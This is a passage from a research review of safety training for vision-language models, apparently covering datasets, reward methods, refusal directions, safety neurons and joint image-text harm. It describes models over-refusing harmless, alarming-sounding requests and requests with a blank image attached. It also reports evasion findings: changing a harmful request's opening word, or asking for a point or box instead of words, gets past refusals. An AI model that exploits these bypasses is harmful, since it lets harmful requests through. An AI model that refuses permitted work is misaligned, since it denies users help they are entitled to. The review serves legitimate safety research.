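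The training data needed to include bad answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on pairs from only the three safest systems and another on pairs from the five least safe. They tested both on harmful text requests that included a phrase nudging the model to comply. The first model answered 65% of the requests and the second 61%, while a model trained on pairs from all twelve systems answered 7%.

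One of the paper's largest improvements is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that the original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 98% of the harmful text instructions in a public set, and that their training reduced this to zero. Zong and colleagues had measured only 6.5% compliance for the original model on the same set. Differences in the surrounding instructions or in how each team counted refusals could explain the gap, but it is so large that the published improvements can't be used to compare the two teams' datasets.

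### Scoring help and harm separately

GPT-4V had to give a single verdict on each pair of answers in SPA-VL. When one answer is more useful and the other is safer, the verdict doesn't record that conflict, and the model learns whatever compromise GPT-4V made.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the two apart. A reward model learns to score how helpful an answer is, and a cost model learns to score how harmful it is. The approach comes from work on text, and *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset of human preferences about text answers, explains how training combines the scores. The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, which can be set at zero. In practice, training maximises

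average reward − λ × average cost

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how heavily harmful answers are penalized. Training adjusts it along with the model. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty grows. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

In the medicine-bottle example, with invented scores, an answer that states the dangerous dose has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. A safe completion that advises ringing a poison line has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0, the first answer scores higher, by 3 to 2. The two are level when λ is 0.5, and the safe completion leads by 3 to 2 when λ is 1. The developer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and training finds the matching λ, whereas a developer using fixed weights would have to guess the right ones in advance.

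*BeaverTails* reports that this training lowered harm scores for a small text model. *Safe RLHF-V* compares the image version with other methods, including training on preferences about helpfulness alone or safety alone, and reports that it balanced helpfulness and safety best. Because the constraint limits only average harm, a model can satisfy it by being very safe on most requests and occasionally giving a very harmful answer. That would be a bad trade-off for instructions on making weapons. The result also depends on the cost model detecting harm correctly.

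### Training the reasoning before the answer

Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's training made models so ready to refuse because the refusals didn't explain what was wrong with the requests. They tried to add that explanation to the training answers.

The MIS dataset contains 4,000 training examples, each with two pictures and a request that connects them. For example, photographs of a camera and a bedroom are harmless on their own, but a request to install the camera in the bedroom without anyone noticing makes the combination harmful. A large open model wrote each answer by describing the pictures, working out what the user might intend, and then giving a safe response. The researchers added 500 ordinary examples and named the training method MIRage.

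Before training, InternVL2.5 gave harmful answers to 80% of the easier requests and 85% of the harder ones on the MIS test. After training, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of each. Its average on five general tests rose from 60.5% to 61.3%, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the method improves safety without any loss of general ability.

The paper's own results on another test, MSSBench, show a different drawback of MIRage, which made InternVL2.5 worse at handling harmless requests. MSSBench pairs an innocent-sounding request with different pictures, some of which make the request dangerous. Before training, InternVL2.5 handled 99.7% of the harmless cases correctly but only 3% of the dangerous ones, so it was hardly using the picture to judge danger. After MIRage, it caught 40% of the dangerous cases but handled only 87.7% of the harmless ones correctly.

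Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's answers to harmful requests as short explanations and left its pictures and requests unchanged, so comparing the two versions on MSSBench is a fairly clean test of what the reasoning adds. Trained on the plain refusals, InternVL2.5 got 63.3% of the harmless cases and 60.3% of the dangerous ones right. Trained on the explanations, it got 88.3% and 35.4%. The average is 62% both times. A model that ignored the picture would average 50%, and MIRage itself reached 64%. For Qwen2-VL, explanations lowered the average from 63% to 57%. On this evidence, reasoned answers made the models less inclined to refuse but not much better at telling a dangerous situation from a safe one.

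Written explanations also teach the model to imitate someone else's reasoning. Reinforcement learning lets it try answers of its own. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same request, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. The strength of the push is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

SafeGRPO, which Rong, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this to picture safety and bases the rewards on rules instead of a learned reward model. A rule might give an answer 1 if its verdict on the request matches a known label and 0 otherwise. If two of eight answers earn 1, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of those two gets a push of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that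 request.

Anyone can inspect fixed rules, and using them means there is no learned judge whose quirks a model could exploit. But a rule can check a verdict much more easily than the usefulness of advice. Writing eight answers to every request is also slow. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) needed about 41 hours to train a small model this way on one chip, compared with 8 hours for their own method.

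Deng and colleagues start from a cheaper source of guidance, notes on what the user may be trying to do. They use two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the picture, the request and the notes. The student sees only the picture and the request, as it will when people use it. The student writes one answer, and at each token the researchers compare the probabilities that the student gave to possible next tokens with those the teacher would have given. The loss for an answer of L tokens is

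loss = (1/L) × Σ D(teacher at token t ‖ student at token t)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the teacher gives 0.7 to continuing with advice and 0.3 to continuing with a refusal, while the student gives 0.2 and 0.8, then D is 0.58. Training changes the student until it behaves as though it had read the notes. A reward for the whole answer can't show which sentence was too cautious, but this comparison can.

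The teacher's answers depended heavily on the quality of the notes. When Deng and colleagues gave it notes from an existing dataset, the share of its answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45%. Many of those notes assumed a bad motive that neither the picture nor the request supported. They then had AI agents write new notes that recorded only what the picture and text showed, what remained unclear and which innocent explanations were plausible. With the new notes, 12.1% of the teacher's answers opened with a refusal, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 25% to 41.7%.

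They trained student models on 1,447 such examples and 2,500 ordinary conversations, then compared them with versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, trained by other methods. The first three result columns below give the share of answers that another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated as both fully safe and helpful.

| Training | Joint harm (SIUO and HoliSafe) | Same request, different pictures (MSSBench) | Harmless but alarming (MOSSBench) | General ability |
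|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| VLGuard | 40.8 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 39.8 |
| SPA-VL | 50.3 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 50.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 45.4 | 38.8 | 32.0 | 52.9 |
| Intent notes | 53.5 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 54.5 |

Deng and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, and the measure favors it. The measure probably counts a short refusal as a failure even when the request is harmful, and VLGuard teaches short refusals. SPA-VL's good results are more convincing, since Deng and colleagues had no reason to favor it. It came within about three points of their method on joint harm and within one on alarming but harmless requests, although it used 30,000 pairs and lost more general ability.

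A control experiment supports their account of why the notes work. When they gave the teacher notes from other requests, the student scored 43.6% on joint harm, no better than the model without added training. Evidently the notes had to fit the picture, and general talk about safety wasn't enough. But on MSSBench, where only the picture separates harmless cases from dangerous ones, none of the methods improved on the original model.

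### Do the models learn about harm or about words?

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Mirage* that models fine-tuned on VLGuard rely heavily on a request's first word, and not just its content, to decide whether to refuse it. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless requests begin with the same common question word, and every request in the dataset that begins with "Share" is harmful.

Chen and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 after mixed training with VLGuard. When they reworded harmful requests to begin with the word typical of harmless ones, the model answered 25% of them, up from 0.2%. When they tried three such rewordings of each request, the model gave a harmful answer to at least one of them for 55% of requests. Other rewordings had little effect. The model also refused 92% of harmless requests when they began with "share", compared with 4.5% as originally written. When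 the researchers hid the opening word from the model, it became more likely to refuse if that word was the one typical of harmless requests, and less likely if it was "share".

The same weakness therefore caused both missed harm and over-refusal. It also affects how we should read VLGuard's results, because its test requests came from the same process as its training requests and are presumably worded in similar ways. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, which came from a different process and which nobody had reworded, the VLGuard-trained model refused 69%, up from 15% before the training.

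After a single rewording, the model still refused 70% of the harmful requests, so it must have responded to something about their content and not only to word cues. The three-attempt figure also reflects three chances to fail, and the figure for the original LLaVA-1.5 rose from 64% to 90% under the same conditions.

There is some evidence on the other side. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a training set, and the model still refused every harmful privacy picture in the test. Ding and colleagues left out privacy and self-harm and also found that safer behaviour carried over. Memorising forbidden topics can't explain these results, but the models could have learned how harmful requests in the dataset tend to be phrased, so the question isn't settled. A better test would change both the topic and the style of the requests.

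Images can also become cues for refusal. Ding and colleagues gave harmless requests from MSSBench to the VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL. It refused 18% of them as text alone, 33% with the proper image and 42% with a blank white image. A blank image contains nothing objectionable, so the model had evidently learned to refuse more often when any image was present. Qwen2-VL is newer and considerably more capable than LLaVA-1.5, so such shortcuts are unlikely to be confined to old models. It is harder to judge whether the largest commercial models share them, because their developers train on much more varied data and don't publish it.

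Rewriting the data so that harmful and harmless requests begin in the same ways would remove only the word cues that someone had noticed. Chen and colleagues instead propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model and does not need refusals as training targets. They tested two versions. Negative preference optimization resembles DPO but uses only the rejected answers, and it pushes the model's behaviour on harmful requests away from that of a frozen copy. Representation misdirection trains the model to produce a fixed random vector in place of the internal vectors it computes for a harmful request and its harmful answer. Both versions also train on ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

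| LLaVA-1.5 after | Harmful requests answered | Same, reworded (three attempts) | Harmless requests refused | Same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed VLGuard training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Negative preference optimization | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Representation misdirection | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning held up far better when requests were reworded, and it lowered scores by only one or two points on most visual question answering tests. But on harmful SPA-VL requests in their original wording, 17.7% of answers were harmful after representation misdirection, an unlearning method, slightly more than the 14.3% after mixed training.

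The greater problem is that these models often avoid harmful answers by giving irrelevant ones. After representation misdirection, the model refused just 5% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant replies to 94%. Chen and colleagues count these replies as safe, but a model that gives them has learned no more about harm than one that reacts to an opening word. It also can't produce a safe completion, so a parent who sent the photograph of the medicine bottles might get neither the dangerous dose nor the advice to ring a poison line.

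## Why safety learned from text carries over only partly to pictures

In many vision-language models, the language model learned to refuse harmful text before it received any pictures. If refusal depended only on what a request means, it should work equally well when part of that meaning is in a photograph. Researchers can check this with the transfer gap:

transfer gap = safe-response rate on text requests − safe-response rate on matched requests with an image

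If a model responds safely to 90 of 100 harmful text requests, but to only 60 when the harmful part of each request is in an image, its transfer gap is 30 percentage points. Most studies count only refusals as safe, so they may count a good safe completion as a failure. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, since a model that complies with every harmful request has a gap of zero.

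The size of the gap depends heavily on what "matched" means. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. In one version they kept the harmful words and added a harmful picture. In others they replaced the words with a neutral question about the activity shown, so that the harmful content appeared only in the image, either as a scene or as printed words. The table averages their results over the ten models.

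| What the model received | Refused | Gap from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, no image | 92.6% | – |
| Harmful text and harmful picture | 90.9% | 1.7 points |
| Neutral text, harmful words printed in the image | 87.5% | 5.1 points |
| Neutral text, harmful picture | 65.3% | 27.3 points |

The gap in safety between text and pictures almost disappears when the text still contains the harm, and stays small when the model can read the harm as words in the image. It becomes large when the model has to recognise the harm in a scene. Models differ a great deal in this last condition, where Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of requests and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10%.

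The 27-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues selected requests that models mostly refused as text, which raises the figure in the first row. Some pictures may also convey less of the user's purpose than the original sentence did.

Three explanations for the gap are common. Training on pictures may overwrite what the model learned about safety. Image tokens may produce internal activations that don't trigger refusal. Or safety training may have covered too few combinations of input and output.

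### Does training on pictures overwrite refusals?

If visual instruction tuning had erased the model's refusals, it should also have made the model worse at refusing harmful requests in text. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had another model write a caption for each. They then gave each vision-language model either the picture or the caption and told it to describe the harmful content. They also gave the captions to the original language models, before any training on pictures. These are the average refusal rates over the seven categories.

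| Model | Caption, before visual training | Caption, after visual training | Picture, after visual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Visual training lowered the refusal rate for captions by about one point, and by no more than three points in any category, but Qwen-VL-Chat had a transfer gap of 70 points. The loss of safety learned from text can't explain a gap that large, because the text refusals are still there.

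The test counts a description of a bottle of beer as a harmful answer, which few developers' policies would. The comparison between pictures and captions still holds, because the same standard applied to both. The models are old, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often current models refuse harmful pictures.

### The refusal direction

If the model's ability to refuse is intact, perhaps pictures fail to trigger it. To test this, researchers need a way to measure how close a model is to refusing before it writes anything.

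At each layer, the model computes a vector of activations for every token. The vector at the last token of the request is the most useful one, because the model calculates the first word of its answer from it. Researchers record this vector for many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers. The refusal direction at that layer is

r = average activation over refused requests − average activation over answered requests

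A new request with activation *a* then gets a score for how far it lies along this direction:

score = (a − average over answered requests) · r / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The score, called a projection, is 0 for the average answered request and 1 for the average refused one.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If the answered requests average (1, 1) and the refused ones average (4, 5), then r is (3, 4). A request at (2.5, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.5, exactly halfway between the two averages. A request at (−1.5, 6) is far from the first but also scores 0.5, because the projection measures position along r and ignores every other difference between requests.

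A low projection on a harmful picture therefore shows that, in this one respect, the model's internal state resembles its state when it answers. This is a correlation, and something else might have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. To show a cause, researchers have to change the activation, let the model finish running and see whether the answer changes. Arditi and colleagues did this with text models in 2024 and found that refusal depends largely on a single direction.

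Some studies compute the direction from harmful and harmless requests instead of refused and answered ones. The two methods give similar directions if the model refuses nearly everything harmful. Otherwise, the first method mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that language models represent these two things separately.

### Do pictures fail to trigger refusal?

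Xu and colleagues first looked for the layers where refusal of text begins. They took these to be the layers where the probability of apology words suddenly rises more than that of any other words. They then stopped the model from using a caption's harmful words, five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they did this at the layers they had identified. This causal test shows that refusal of text depends on what reaches those layers.

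They next compared the average activations of pictures and their captions at the same layers. The two were much less similar than expected from a separate image-text matching model's scores for the same pairs. This fits the measurements on GLM-5.2, where image tokens came to resemble text only deep inside the model. But the evidence is only correlational, since two activations can differ in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

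In a further causal test, Xu and colleagues added the caption's average activation to every image token. The models then refused many more harmful pictures, especially when the activation was added at the layers that trigger refusal of text. But the added activation carries the caption's meaning, so the researchers had in effect told the model in words what was in the picture. The test therefore shows only that the refusal mechanism still works when it receives something close to text.

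In a more direct test, they trained a new model with an extra loss that pushed each image's activations to resemble its caption's at every layer, and gave it no examples of refusing harmful pictures. It refused 21% of these pictures on average. LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model, refused under 1%, and the language model itself refused 34% of the captions. Closer alignment between pictures and text therefore raised refusals to about three-fifths of the text rate. The new model also received related text from a database, which may account for part of the gain, but even without that text it was safer than ordinary LLaVA.

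*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The experiment derived a direction from the models' activations on harmful text that they reliably refused. Adding this direction to risky image-text requests that the models had failed to refuse raised their refusal scores. At some layers, it affected risky requests more than harmless ones. This selectivity matters because a strong enough push towards refusal would make a model refuse anything. Some safeguards use the same idea while a model is answering.

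### Neurons that pictures and text share

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find the individual neurons behind refusal, where a neuron is one number in a layer's activations. They replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal. They compared this effect with that of 300 other neurons. They then silenced the confirmed candidates and searched twice more, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

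Using harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 such neurons in each model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 points on average, with a range of 8 to 87. It also lowered refusal by 20 points on average when the question was neutral and only the picture was harmful. This is good causal evidence that safety learned from text partly carries over to pictures, since neurons found without any pictures help a model refuse requests that contain harmful ones.

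The same search using harmful pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, and none in two of them. Silencing these neurons had no consistent effect on refusal of new pictures, and in some models it raised refusal by up to 24 points. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the pictures used in the search, yet none of its neurons passed the test, so its refusal of pictures must depend on many neurons together.

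Li and colleagues also conclude that text safety occupies about five directions in the activations and visual safety at least fifty. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, removing the five text directions lowered refusal of text by only five points, and removing a hundred lowered it by seven. The effect levelled off early mainly because removing directions barely affected refusal of text, so the paper's neuron results are stronger.

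Developers describe four of the ten models as trained on images and text from the start. These four showed the same imbalance between text and pictures, so attaching vision to a finished language model can't be its whole cause.

Other researchers put more weight on what the two kinds of input share. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports moderate overlap between the safety neurons for text and image risks. *One Anchor for All* (2026) selects the neurons that respond to both kinds of risk and uses them to extend English safety training to other languages and to pictures. Neither result really conflicts with Li and colleagues' findings, because a model can have some shared neurons and still depend mostly on the ones that text activates.

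### Where a safety judgement forms

In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to follow a safety judgement through a model's layers. They built 117 pairs of inputs, each differing in one small detail that changes whether the picture and question together are safe. In 57 pairs a word changes. For example, a question about a photograph of a railing at the edge of a drop changes from standing behind the railing to standing beyond it. In the other 60 the picture changes, as when a traffic light turns from green to red. The picture and the question are each harmless on their own, so these are cases of joint harm.

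The researchers asked three models to classify each combination as safe or unsafe. They then copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe run, one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe run) / (P safe run − P unsafe run)

where P is the probability that the model calls the combination safe. If P is 0.1 in the unsafe run and 0.9 in the safe run, and copying raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, recovery is 0.75.

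In the early layers, copying the changed word or the changed part of the picture shifted the verdict. In later layers this stopped working, and copying the last token of the input worked instead. The switch came at almost the same depth for both kinds of change: layers 45 and 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 19 and 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B, and 26 of 48 for both in Gemma 3 12B. Once these models detect the relevant detail, they seem to reach a verdict in much the same place whether it is a word or part of a picture.

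The difference may lie in how often the models notice that a situation is unsafe. They told the safe and unsafe versions apart in 53% to 75% of the word pairs, but in only 25% to 42% of the picture pairs. These figures are consistent with a transfer gap but don't properly measure one, because the two sets contain different situations and used different instructions. The tracing covers only pairs that a model got right, so it can't show where the model's mistakes arise.

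The copying experiments show that an activation can cause a model's verdict to change, but not that the activation is necessary for the verdict. A separate correlational test used projections much like the refusal score. At the layer of the switch, they predicted each model's own verdict well, including its errors, but predicted the correct label less well. A clear "safe" signal inside a model is therefore evidence of the model's verdict, which may be wrong. Moreover, the researchers had the models classify requests, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer a user.

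### When the answer is a point or a box

Many vision-language models can answer with coordinates as well as text, marking either a point or a box around part of the picture. Software can then click on the spot or send a robot arm to it without a person reading the answer first.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Riverside, tested whether refusals carry over when a model is asked to answer with a point or box on a picture. They made 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair have the same picture, question and purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. One pair about social bias uses a photograph of a divided neighbourhood and asks which group of people uses drugs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered in words that nothing in the picture could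 settle this, but when asked for a location, it drew a box around some of the people.

The pairs cover direct harm (659), social bias (14,578) and physical safety around robots (164). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models (Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B). The table gives the average over the five models.

| Type of harm | Refused, answer in words | Refused, point or box | Difference |
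|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% | 43.5 points |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% | 59.2 points |
| Physical safety | 43.8% | 12.7% | 31.1 points |

Every model refused less often in every category when the request asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but its refusal rate on social bias still fell from 88.9% to 40.9%, and VisionReasoner's fell from 86.1% to 0.6%. This is the same kind of failure as the transfer gap defined above, though not an example of it, because both versions of the request include the picture. If anything, the study understates the drop, because an AI judge counted a point on a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, and some of those points may have been failed attempts to locate the right object.

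VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On social bias, it reasoned that it should refuse in 64.5% of cases, yet it still marked a location with a box in over 99% of cases.

Shayegani and colleagues tested whether a format that demands coordinates leaves models no room to refuse. They told the models in a system message to refuse dangerous requests, and in another version let them return dummy coordinates as a refusal. Claude refused considerably more often, reaching 88% on direct harm. No other model refused more than 40% of location requests in any category, and VisionReasoner stayed below 5%. Allowing dummy coordinates also made Qwen3-VL refuse 43.7% of one set of harmless questions in words, none of which it had refused before.

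Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL and VisionReasoner on 120 to 300 refusals, most or all of them for location requests. They added 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests, which the models answered normally, and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. They trained only the language model and left the image encoder and projector unchanged. The table shows the versions that learned to refuse in plain words.

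| Share of requests | Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after | VisionReasoner-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm refused, words | 78.0% → 92.9% | 41.0% → 94.8% |
| Direct harm refused, location | 9.7% → 96.5% | 3.9% → 97.4% |
| Social bias refused, words | 88.8% → 93.0% | 86.1% → 96.6% |
| Social bias refused, location | 15.0% → 92.8% | 0.6% → 95.8% |
| Physical safety refused, words | 45.7% → 79.9% | 20.1% → 89.0% |
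| Physical safety refused, location | 4.9% → 68.9% | 3.0% → 85.4% |
| Harmless but alarming refused (MOSSBench) | 15.3% → 24.7% | 2.3% → 13.0% |
| Ordinary locations correct | 65.5% → 65.4% | 62.4% → 64.1% |

The physical safety results are the most impressive, because the training contained nothing from that category. Qwen3-VL still refused some harmful requests less often than others. It refused 97% of location requests aimed at people, but only about 60% of those aimed at property or at the robot itself. Over-refusal also rose by around ten points on alarming but harmless questions. The researchers' own harmless controls would not have revealed this drawback, since over-refusal on them never exceeded 5.3%. Results were broadly similar for other versions of the models, which returned dummy coordinates with each refusal so that software that needs coordinates wouldn't break.

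To find the cause of the difference, the researchers retrained Qwen3-VL without any safety examples that asked for locations. Its refusals in words still improved on direct harm and physical safety, but its refusals of location requests fell to 3% or less in every category, lower than before training. When they instead removed the safety examples answered in words, the model refused more often both in words and when asked for locations, but it also refused 55% of the harmless questions in MOSSBench. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the first version had only 20 refusals to learn from and the second had 100. But 20 were enough to change how the model answered in words, so quantity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

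This tests the causal effect of training data and is the best evidence that safety training had covered too few combinations. It doesn't directly show why the commercial models fail, because their training data is private.

Shayegani and colleagues also projected activations onto a direction derived from harmful and harmless text. Before fine-tuning, harmful location requests lay close to the harmless average. Afterwards they had moved towards the harmful average, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. These results are correlational, but they suggest that activation shift and narrow training are compatible explanations. The missing examples would cause the problem, which would appear inside the model as activations that fall short of triggering refusal.

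### Attaching any image at all

Attaching even a blank image can make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models harmless text requests with and without a blank image. The image made little difference for most ordinary requests, but for harmless requests that sound alarming, refusal rates rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

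In several models, the colour, size or content of an irrelevant image also changed the refusal rate. Refusing more often when an image is attached could be sensible caution if people tend to attach images to riskier requests, but then it shouldn't matter which uninformative image is attached. The direction of the effect also varied. In two open models, a blank image made harmful answers more common, by more than 30 points. Telling a model to ignore the image removed little of the effect.

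The study treated the models as black boxes, so it doesn't show what happens inside them, but it does rule out some causes. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text had no such effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, and that model showed the shift even when run on the researchers' own computers, with no outside filter. In three generations of one open model family, the increase in refusal was 8, 1 and 28 points from oldest to newest, so the effect isn't necessarily smaller in newer models. Ding and colleagues found that a blank white image raised refusals in a model trained on VLGuard, which looks like the same phenomenon.

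This complicates the transfer gap, which combines two effects:

transfer gap = (text rate − blank-image rate) + (blank-image rate − harmful-image rate)

The gap between a model's refusal rate on text and its refusal rate with a harmful image combines the effect of attaching any image with the effect of what the image shows. In Li and colleagues' figures for directly harmful requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% as text, 85.2% with a blank image and 76.9% with a harmful one, so attachment alone accounts for 5.5 points of its 13.8-point gap. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% as text and 95.6% with either image. Attachment therefore accounts for its entire gap of −10 points, which could be mistaken for excellent safety on pictures.

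### Is safety training on text enough?

If refusals carried over well, developers could skip the expensive work of building image-text safety data. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues argued for something close to this, reporting that machine unlearning on text alone also protected models against harmful requests with images. Xu and colleagues got a weaker result when they tried the method on their own pictures. It raised average refusal to 13%, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 34% for the language model on captions.

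The two results may differ because of what the questions contained. In 2025, Hu and colleagues argued that in many existing tests, the text gives away the harm in the picture. If a photograph of a knife comes with a question about stabbing someone, a model can refuse without looking at the photograph, and training on text will seem to have worked on images. Their benchmark of image-text requests, VLSBench, removes such clues from the text, so the model has to use the picture.

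Li and colleagues' results support the objection, since their models refused far less often when only the picture was harmful. Present evidence suggests that text-only training protects a model fairly well when the harm is in words, including words printed in an image, but rather poorly when the model has to recognise the harm in a scene.

A fair test would give the model the same harmful request in words and in a picture, and the question accompanying the picture would not reveal the request by itself. It would include a blank image, to separate the effect of attaching an image from the effect of what the image shows. It would also check that the model can recognise what is in the picture, since a model that mistakes a weapon for a toy is failing at vision more than at safety. Finally, it would pair the harmful requests with harmless ones, both chosen without regard to how often models refuse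 the text versions. None of the studies above meets all of these conditions.

When the question is neutral, it may be unclear what the user wants, and a model that describes the picture helpfully may have done nothing wrong. A test can avoid this ambiguity only if people who see both the picture and the question agree that answering would do harm.

### What later fine-tuning can undo

Overwriting doesn't explain the original gap, but it can happen later, because businesses and hobbyists often train a finished model further for one particular job. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues' summary of *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Gulati and Raval found that such training can sharply change a model's safety, well beyond the subject of the new examples. The damage was substantially greater when they tested the model with images than with text alone.

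In the Apple experiments, for example, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for directly harmful location requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8% after training that included ordinary location tasks but no refusals of harmful ones. Over the same training, its refusals in words rose from 78% to 86.5%, so a developer who rechecked only the written answers would have concluded that the model had become safer.

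## Judging the picture and the words together

Joint harm is harm that follows from a picture and words together when each alone is harmless. A model could refuse harmful pictures as reliably as harmful sentences and still fail to catch it. Suppose someone sends a photograph and asks for a good exercise to do right here. The model should suggest one if the photograph shows a gym, but if it shows the edge of a cliff, suggesting star jumps could get the person killed, even though the question is innocent and the photograph is an ordinary holiday picture.

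Separate checks of the picture and the text can detect harm in either one. However accurate they are, they can't detect joint harm, because the evidence is only in the two together. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Picture | Words | Together | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | A gym: "What's a good exercise to do here?" | Suggest one |
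| Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | A cliff edge, with the same question | Warn about the drop and suggest moving back first |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | A gym: "How can I get my rival to pull a muscle?" | Decline |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | A poster mocking fat people: "Which exercise is the man doing?" | Name the exercise |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | The same poster: "Write another line for this." | Decline |
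| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | The same poster: "Which of these insults would hurt my classmate most?" | Decline |

The table has no row for harmful words that a picture makes harmless. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues found practically no such cases when they labelled thousands of image-text pairs for *VLSU* (2026), because a clearly harmful request stays harmful whatever the picture shows. "How do I kill this?" is ambiguous on its own rather than harmful, so pairing it with a photograph of a dandelion is not an exception.

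### Seeing, combining and answering

A good response to the cliff photograph takes three steps. The model has to recognize that the drop matters more than the sea view. It has to combine this with the request and work out that the exercise would happen at the edge. Then it has to choose an answer that fits. A failure at any step can produce the same cheerful advice about star jumps, so a developer can't tell from a count of bad answers whether to improve the model's vision, its reasoning or the way it chooses answers.

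An example in Barrios and Barrios (2026), *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, separates the last step from the other two. They asked two small models for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture looked down on a rail yard, and the other showed someone standing on the track. When told to judge safety, both models gave the track picture a higher probability of being unsafe. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% for the yard and 70.4% for the track, and Qwen3.5-2B gave 8.5% and 26.9%. Both had apparently detected something relevant, though a correct ranking doesn't prove that they recognised the hazard. With a 50% cut-off, Qwen3.5-2B would still label the track picture safe. When the researchers asked only the camera question, without mentioning safety, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track.

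Different tests therefore cover different steps. Rating a model's written answer tests all three steps. Asking the model for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" tests only seeing and combining, so a model that gives the right verdict may still write a bad answer. Giving the model an accurate caption of the picture removes most of the need to see, so any improvement indicates how much poor vision was lowering the model's performance.

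### How often models miss joint harm

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, built a benchmark, SIUO, entirely from cases where the picture and the words are harmful only in combination. They wrote 167 cases by hand, either by thinking of a risky situation and searching for a picture to fit it, or by finding an everyday photograph on social media and writing words that made it risky. In one case, a user wants to sing to celebrate finishing their exams, and the photograph shows a library. In another, a user asks which tool would cut a piece off a statue to take home, and the model has to recognize the statue as part of China's Terracotta Army. People then rated the models' written answers.

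Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o invent cases for 2,000 photographs. Only 102 passed filtering and human review, so good examples of joint harm are apparently hard to produce in large numbers. Two commercial services' content filters allowed about 95% of the inputs, as expected if each part is harmless by itself.

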